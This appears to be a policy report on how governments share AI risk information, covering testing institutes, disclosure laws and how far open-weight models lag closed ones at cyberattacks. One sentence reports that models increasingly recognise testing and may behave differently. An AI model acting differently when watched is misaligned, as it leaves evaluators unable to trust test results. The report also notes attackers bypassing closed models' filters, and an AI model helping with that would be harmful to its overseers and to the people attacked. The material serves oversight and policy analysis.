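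A shared frontier model would fill that gap better than anything else available to these states. Their testers could follow it through training, study it without safeguards and inspect its weights whenever they liked. Because it would differ from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, testing it would show roughly what models of that strength can do, but not how a particular American model behaves. Building it would also take years and cost more than 5,000 times AISI's annual budget. A government that mainly wants to understand the risks would learn more, and much sooner, by hiring testers, buying enough chips to run the best open-weight models and continuing to press for access to the closed ones.

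## The case for informing many governments through international bodies and disclosure laws

Most governments will not have a testing institute soon, and many could not pay for the chips to run a large open-weight model. Supporters of wider disclosure want these governments to learn about severe risks even if they have no alliance with the United States, because attacks and accidents can spread beyond an alliance's borders. An attacker can use a badly defended server in Nairobi to break into a bank in London, and a pathogen made with a model's help in one country can spread to all the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that health care, finance and education in many countries now depend on the same few models, so one fault can cause failures in many places at once.

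Sharing information about AI risks among many governments has political support. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "facts we can trust—and share—across countries", the news site Common Dreams reported. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

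Sending every finding to every government would be reckless, because a working method for getting a model to produce an attack is more useful to a criminal than to a ministry. Someone therefore has to decide which findings are safe to share.

### Thurnherr's tests

In 2025, Thurnherr designed a framework to help the British and American institutes decide what information to share with the international network. An institute first asks whether sharing the information would build trust, help other institutes do more, or bring countries closer to agreement on risks and standards. If so, it then asks whether the information could include a company's sensitive proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone misuse a model or help a rival build a better one.

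If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute should share the information. If the answers are uncertain, it decides case by case, according to national priorities. If the danger is clear, it keeps the information out of the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally privately.

| Class | What the institute does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Shares by default | Lessons on how to build an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
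| "Gray Area" | Decides case by case | Early research; test results on released models; detailed testing methods; forecasts of what future models will do |
| "High Trust" | Keeps it out of the network | Test results and model access before release; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets |

Thurnherr puts forecasts in the middle class because a prediction that a model will help with a particular crime gives criminals a reason to steal that model. Incident reports are in the last class because a detailed one could show the next thief how to break into an AI company. A vaguer version might be safe to share.

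A month before a model's release, AISI might find in testing that the model can take over a simulated corporate network in an afternoon, starting with one employee's password. Other governments would clearly benefit from knowing this, but the result describes an unreleased product and would interest the developer's competitors. A leak would also tell rival states what the model can do. The finding would be High Trust, so AISI would not tell Kenya's institute. On the day of release it would move to the Gray Area, and AISI would have to weigh the developer's likely annoyance against the benefit of telling others. By then attackers could buy the model too, though with safeguards.

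AISI could do better by splitting up the finding. Its definition of a "takeover" and its scoring software easily pass both tests. The prompts that produced the attack are a detailed testing method, so they belong in the Gray Area at best. If the model exploited an unknown flaw in a commercial product, only the product's maker should get the details until a patch exists. The rest is advice to expect attackers to move through company networks faster and to protect administrator accounts accordingly. This advice names no developer and contains nothing an attacker could learn from, so AISI could send it to the whole network before release. Thurnherr herself wants future work to use finer categories. The recipients would have to trust AISI, though, because the evidence would stay in London.

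The framework also assumes that the institute holding a finding is free to decide what to do with it. If the NSA had run the same test, its secrecy rules would have determined what happened to the finding before anyone considered Thurnherr's questions.

### What the network of institutes shares

The network Thurnherr wrote for has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At their first meeting, the members promised to share, "as appropriate", research findings, technical tools and their own test results.

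In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

Since then the members have mainly published advice on method. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agree, including that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and check whether a model's safeguards also work in other languages. The members have left open what testers should share.

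In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first guide to good practice for independent testers. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model to perform at its best, and what to record. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute published an article on the open question alongside the guide. The Canadians want testers to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, but to practise "selective disclosure" by withholding weapons-related datasets and ways around safeguards. Thurnherr makes a similar distinction between what to share and what to withhold.

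The American government founded the network and still takes part, but it now describes its purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives CAISI the task of furthering practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and says CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the network's discussions. CAISI hosted the meeting that led to the eight points, and the July guide builds on NIST's guidance for testers. A country that follows the guide therefore learns a partly American method, but the guide does not give it American findings.

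None of these publications by the network contains a finding about an unreleased model. Sceptics of large bodies would expect this, because they think each member shares only what it would be willing to see in a newspaper.

The advice is still useful because a good guide makes an inexperienced team less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. Institutes that meet regularly can also make private arrangements, as Britain has done with Australia and Canada. But Thurnherr warns that if the institutes all adopt the same methods, they may all miss the same danger. The network also reaches few of the governments that know least. Kenya is its only African member, and it has no Latin American members.

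### Reports that any government can read

The *International AI Safety Report* reaches many more governments. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, commented on the drafts. AISI supplies part of the secretariat. The United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to endorse the final version.

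A ministry with no testers can learn a good deal from the report by Bengio and colleagues. They report that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. They also note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report covers the main methods of judging risk and the weaknesses of each. For instance, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a reassuring result may mean little.

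However, the report covers only evidence published before December 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after the report appeared, so a government that relied on it that summer would have had an outdated picture of what AI could do in a cyberattack. The two interim updates published between the first and second editions help, but updates can also cover only what others have already published. The report also cannot reveal what developers keep private. Bengio and colleagues name this as one of the main obstacles to managing the risks, and say that companies disclose little about their training data and don't publish much of what they learn from their own tests.

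The United Nations now also has a scientific panel, with 40 members from all its regions. It presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting that *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. When the organisers asked participants for their priorities before the meeting, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently worry more about their shortage of skilled people and computers than about not knowing other countries' secrets.

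The UN process may not last. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has scheduled only one more meeting of governments, in New York in May 2027. The adviser the White House sent to Geneva spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

China is building an alternative. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In July a Chinese government research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. A state that cannot get help from the United States or the United Kingdom may get it from China, but it would still depend on what the stronger partner chose to share.

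### The Manchester Compact and an atomic agency for AI

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that would put sharing information about risks among its aims. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

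- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would do most to close knowledge gaps. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own. But AISI would presumably still need a developer's consent before telling those governments about an unreleased model. AISI is also due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

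One advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China both belong to it, whereas China is not in the network of institutes. Kenya is not a G20 member, but the African Union is. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. That support is far from certain, because the United States would not endorse a scientific report and China is setting up its own organisation.

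Britain's position also has a weakness, because the government is asking other countries to support a kind of openness that it does not currently require of developers at home. It wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

A more ambitious proposal would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Belfield, who also proposed the joint allied training project, has described an AI agency that would check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

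An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have an advantage over a network whose members pass findings to one another, because its members would learn a few important facts from a source that none of them controlled. The IAEA tells its members whether a country is keeping its nuclear commitments, but it keeps the technical details of a plant confidential. An AI agency could likewise tell Kenya that a developer had failed to control a dangerous model, without telling anyone how to misuse it.

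Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency unlikely because nobody can control how the technology spreads (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He has a point about finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy. But training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a large facility that inspectors could visit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier models, and that independent auditors can verify compliance.

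The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. The United States and China would probably demand the same privilege for AI, which is a more serious difficulty because American and Chinese laboratories are the ones other governments most need to know about.

### What the law makes developers disclose

A government that regulates developers can, without waiting for an international agreement, require them to disclose what they know. Anything they publish to comply with one country's law is available to every other country.

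The EU's AI Act places the heaviest demands on developers. They have extra duties for any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

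A code of practice completed in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks. They also supply a report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the European market. The report describes what the model can do, how the company and any outside testers examined it, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to make a first report, and it has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

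The AI Office should therefore know much more than the public about models on sale in Europe. It must protect trade secrets, but the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to keep it secure. In principle, the Commission could brief a Kenyan regulator under this provision. AISI might not qualify, because it is not a regulator.

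California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and places the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how much outside testers were involved. Officials in other countries can read these documents the day they are published. The companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why.

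Incidents are harder to follow from abroad. Developers must report the most serious ones to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state may pass these reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without identifying details, too late to help anyone respond to an attack.

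New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI, so neither law is certain to last.

### Models that stay inside the company

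Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. AISI told Burnham in a letter of 29 November that companies are already using AI to develop new models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. A spy could steal an unreleased model, or the model could attack somebody else's computers, before any outsider knew it existed.

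Disclosure laws deal poorly with these models. Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but says the obligations for models with systemic risk should always apply. Lawyers could therefore argue either side of whether the Act covers a model with systemic risk that is used only internally. The Commission may learn from the two-week notice that a company has trained a large model, but not whether the model can take over a corporate network.

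California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, and a company may have released a model and trained its successor before the first one arrives.

None of the three laws clearly requires a company to tell the public or a foreign government what an unreleased model can do. Legislators could close this gap by requiring disclosure once a company starts using a model for its own work. The Manchester Compact might also close it, because its call for openness about risks does not mention release.

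### Silence, and reports that nobody can check

Some companies might respond to stricter disclosure duties by writing less down. If a developer must publish its test results, its lawyers will prefer vague ones, and its managers may avoid tests that could embarrass the company. The developer could also release its models later in countries that require too much information.

Companies already withhold information when they have no legal duty to disclose it, and Anthropic broke no British law when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A legal duty would at least make some omissions offences. The EU's arrangement also gives companies less reason to be vague, because the AI Office receives the full report in confidence and the public gets at most a summary. Other governments then know less than the Commission, unless it uses its power to share information.

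A duty to report is also weak if nobody can check the reports. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation and protects employees who reveal serious dangers, but its law does not give inspectors the right to run a model. The Commission has the power to evaluate models itself, but it needs enough skilled testers to do so.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, following the example of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who worked there every day could follow a model from its first internal use, long before a disclosure law required a report on it.

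They would work under American rules, so a foreign government might never see what they found. But the proposal also calls on federal agencies to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. If the agencies also published each model's level, a Kenyan ministry could learn that a new model was at the highest level for cyberattacks and start preparing, without seeing the tests.

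## How much a government without access fails to know, and for how long

Each of these views assumes that a government learns something from running a model that it could not learn by reading about it. If that were wrong, Britain would have lost little when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and a country that read developers' disclosures would hardly need its own testers. Nobody can directly measure what a government fails to know, but testers have compared the models any government can download with those that only a few can examine without safeguards. The difference shows roughly how out of date an excluded government's own tests will be.

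### Open models run several months behind

The estimate of four to seven months comes from the most detailed comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models that had done about as well on the same tasks, and counted the months between their release dates.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short exercises in skills such as breaking into websites, cracking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. They range from exercises suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

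AISI also ran the models ten times each on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has far fewer simulated networks than exercises. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan.

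In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. It made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other testers got similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, gives a longer lag for hacking alone, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3. These estimates agree about as well as one could expect, given that they rest on different tests and models.

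A few months matter a lot when models improve this fast. AISI tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if the best closed model could reliably complete a three-hour task, a model four months behind would manage a task of about an hour and forty minutes, and one seven months behind would manage about an hour. The newest closed models have since exceeded that trend.

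### The hardest tasks

A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between tasks. The clearest example is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the two institutes a week later, relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine come from ExploitBench, which gives a model credit for up to 16 milestones on each. Early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice.

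Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Its score was more than half the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview earlier that month, but Kimi K3 earned all its credit on the lower milestones. It never reached the last one, running code in the browser, which the best closed models reached on about 20 flaws. That milestone matters most to an attacker because running code can be the first step in taking over the computer, whereas crashing the browser is only a nuisance.

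On "The Last Ones", the average misled in the other direction, understating what Kimi K3 could do. The model completed the whole attack on a company in one of its ten attempts. Its average was step 17, about halfway through, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 and well short of the best American models at 28.5. But an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed.

AISI's July comparison has a related weakness. Only eight of its 70 exercises were at expert level. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on those too, but Opus 4.6 came out in February, before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a sharp improvement in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match that improvement.

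The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness on exploits. This is plausible because a company can copy only the answers it can get, and closed models block many requests for working attacks. If so, open models may keep pace on ordinary tasks but fall further behind on dangerous ones. However, nobody outside Moonshot can check how it trained Kimi K3.

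The closed models soon improved further. In September SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench. The flaws in the test were public, so the model might have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

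AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how suddenly a model can cross a threshold. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the usual rules of good defence, whereas its predecessor, "The Last Ones", represents a weakly defended company with a route in that the designers left on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the new range, which has no planted route, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

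Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, head of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

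If a ministry had concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that a properly configured network was safe, it would have been wrong one model generation later. The range has no human defenders, so Astra's results there don't prove that it could get past an alert security team, but many hospitals don't have such a team on duty at night.

### A model restricted in April, worked through

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A government could have made a first estimate of when criminals would have an equally capable model by adding AISI's lag to that date. A lag of four to seven months would give August to November 2026, and the longer lag of 2025 would give October 2026 to February 2027.

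This assumes that Mythos Preview was a normal step forward, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, finds the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. On the old trend, closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026. If open models followed the same trend four to seven months later, they would get there between March and June 2027.

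| Assumption | Months after April 2026 | Open equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Lag measured in 2026 | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Lag measured through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Lag measured in 2026, plus 7 months for the jump | 11 to 14 | March to June 2027 |

The last row is a rough estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 3 to 13 months for how far ahead Mythos Preview was, which puts the date between November 2026 and December 2027.

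Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges and concludes that the lag has broadly held. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the April model, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was available by November, about seven months later. This is at the late end of the range that the simplest calculation gave.

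The evidence is thin, though. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few runs, these differences could easily be luck. These tests also measure attacks on networks, while Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit writing, at which Kimi K3 was very weak in July. Both calculations could therefore be right, with open models catching up on network attacks in November and on browser exploits some time in 2027.

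Access gave a government time to prepare before attackers had equally capable models. AISI had Mythos Preview before the announcement in April and could study it for about seven months before anyone could download a model as capable. It could use that time to try the model on copies of British systems, see which defences failed and have them fixed. ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Its head start over the general public was about two months, so it missed most of the benefit. A German or Kenyan agency that relied on open models had no head start, because it got Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same day as criminals did.

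The head start was shorter against an attacker who could get round a closed model's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that by 30 April AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was a public product, so an attacker who stole an account or bypassed the filters might have had much of the capability Anthropic was holding back within a month. A newer version of Mythos Preview later clearly outperformed GPT-5.5, so the restriction still kept some capability from attackers.

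The lag starts again with each new model, so by the time an excluded government learns what Mythos Preview could do, it doesn't know what a newer model can do. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, AISI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra or about to. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can solve Zero Energy. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, they would match Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. Martin cites a similar forecast from the NCSC that open models will reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

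### What the sceptics get right

Some people doubt that the excluded governments missed much. They point out that finding software flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and that Mythos Preview was clearly exceptional only at exploiting them. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence largely supports them.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise came from the newer model being better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had just offered its Glasswing partners free credits to look for them. The same credits for an older model would surely have raised the numbers too, but nobody has tested how much.

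Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a better test because several other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find, while a regional hospital's records system would have many more.

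According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE goes further, claiming that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as discoveries by Mythos Preview. This weakens the view that only a frontier model could have revealed the danger, but how much depends on how much help the small models had. If someone shows a model the right hundred lines of code and asks what is wrong with them, most of the search is already done. Still, a defender can split a program into small pieces and have a cheap model inspect each one. That produces many false alarms, which somebody has to check. Mythos Preview had an advantage here because it could often prove that a flaw was real by exploiting it.

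Tests of GLM-5.2 also support the sceptics. Aspen Digital reports that in evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 compared well with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

A German ministry that was refused Mythos in April could therefore have searched its tax software with an older model and probably found many of the same flaws, though it would have needed more staff to separate real flaws from false alarms. Lack of access did more harm to officials who had to judge the threat, because they needed to know how many of those flaws an attacker could turn into working break-ins, and how fast. Estimates based on older models were badly out of date.

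AISI has also published much of what it learned. An official in Nairobi can read how often Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and both Astra models succeeded, and in several cases what the attempts cost. AISI published the Zero Energy results with a technical report 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra and about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. For the headline result alone, the knowledge gap between officials in London and Nairobi on that model lasted less than three weeks.

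Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an outside testing firm, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including a popular database system. Irregular is notifying those responsible for the software and describes the flaws publicly only in general terms, since some may still be present in systems in use. That is the right decision, but it means a reader who runs a national health database cannot tell whether it contains the flaw, whereas a tester with the model and a copy of the database could look for it.

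### Lack of access or lack of attention

Anton Leicht has suggested that the problem for many governments is inattention rather than lack of access. If he is right, a government that ignored AISI's report on Mythos Preview in April would also have ignored the model if it had been given access.

Current attacks fit this explanation. In November the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers combine software designed for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so the victims could have fixed them without knowing anything about frontier models.

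But the people behind these attacks used cheap, available tools, so the attacks show little about what the same people will do with an open equivalent of Astra. The NCSC can also count only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker with a new exploit for a database system would be harder to detect than one who tries old passwords faster.

Leicht's explanation fits some governments better than others. The EU was paying attention in the spring of 2026, when it spent months asking for access to Mythos. Germany founded an institute after a public debate about a model that its officials had never used. Without access, the EU started late, and Germany's institute was promising but had little to test. Many poorer countries are in a different position. Anyone with the hardware has been able to run GLM-5.2 since June, and AISI estimates that one long attack on its test network with that model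 costs about $46. Anthropic is not responsible if a government has never tried a test of this kind. Inattention may not be the reason either, since many ministries lack the staff to run one.

Access can also draw a government's attention to the risks, but only if the government already has testers. A minister who hears that a model has broken into a copy of the ministry's own network will probably act sooner than one who reads about a test on a simulated company in Britain. A government without testers could start more cheaply by making one official responsible for reading what AISI publishes and deciding what to do about it.

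### What Washington doesn't know about China

The American government has the best view of American models but a much poorer view of Chinese ones. Moonshot had no reason to give CAISI early access to Kimi K3, so American testers first saw it as a finished product. When they and their British colleagues published their assessment on 23 July, Moonshot was not yet due to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI and CAISI give a wider margin of error for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability than for any other model's, because they based the estimate on ExploitBench alone.

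CAISI can learn more once it has the weights. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and repeated two of the developer's published tests to check that the model was working properly. Z.ai had advertised the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have been in its training data. An official who relied on Z.ai's claim would have thought China was closer to the frontier than it was.

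American tests can also make Chinese models look weaker than they are. CAISI tested only versions that still had the refusals their developers had trained into them. A Chinese military laboratory with the same weights could remove the refusals, train the model further on its own records of attacks and run it for as long as it liked. It could do the same with models that Chinese companies have never released. American intelligence agencies may know something about such work, but nobody could learn about it from CAISI's scores.

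Even an accurate test goes out of date quickly. Kimi K3's successor came out three months after the joint assessment and matched Mythos 5, which the US government had considered so dangerous in June that it kept the model from all foreigners. American officials could measure the new model only because Moonshot chose to release it. If the Chinese government stopped such releases, American officials would have to judge the next model much as a German official judges Mythos 5.1, from the developer's claims and whatever the public version can do.

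## Whether public warnings can replace classified findings

Governments that cannot test a model depend on warnings from those that can, and a good warning may be enough. A German hospital can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. But the German government has to decide how urgent the patch is, what other work to postpone and whether to believe the warning. In December 2026 the United States announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not say which encryption. Other governments had to make those decisions, some with much more information than others.

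### The encryption disclosures

Cryptography keeps outsiders from reading messages and lets computers check that a website or software update is genuine. Much of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that rest on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to calculate, could solve both problems. Nobody is publicly known to have built one big enough, but governments have been moving for years to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer.

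On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the ONCD said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies added that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, and called the threat "significant".

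That night a group of American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details. EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) carries a Reuters report whose journalists could not reconcile the NSA's description of the threat as "significant" with the less alarming joint statement.

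Both descriptions could be right. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. That is serious for a diplomat's cable that must stay secret for twenty years, but much less so for a card payment. The NSA was writing mainly for people who keep long-term secrets, but readers had to work this out for themselves and could not be sure they were right.

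The Financial Times soon named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies behind the discoveries, according to Claessens (2026) in *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?* The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research, according to Lausson (2026) in *Les progrès IA sur la cryptographie sont graves*.

Many people confused the secret discoveries with results that Anthropic had published two days before the warning, which concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum methods. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says Anthropic's attack would need more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, while the universe contains an estimated 2^256 electrons. The attack needs far more computation than ones already known, and matters only because later researchers might improve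 on its approach. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" and concerned other algorithms.

### What each government said

Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". But he confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and he did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption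 threat* (2026).

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said on the same day that it saw no immediate large-scale threat and recommended a rapid switch. It also said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken current encryption. This is only weak evidence that the BSI had not seen the finding, because a briefed agency bound to secrecy might have said the same.

At a briefing in Brussels, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission shared the NSA's concerns. The Commission could share those concerns without having seen the NSA's evidence. It wanted the EU to adopt its planned Quantum Act quickly and kept its 2030 target for protecting critical infrastructure, HuffPost Greece reported. It did not make clear whether it had started upgrading its own encryption.

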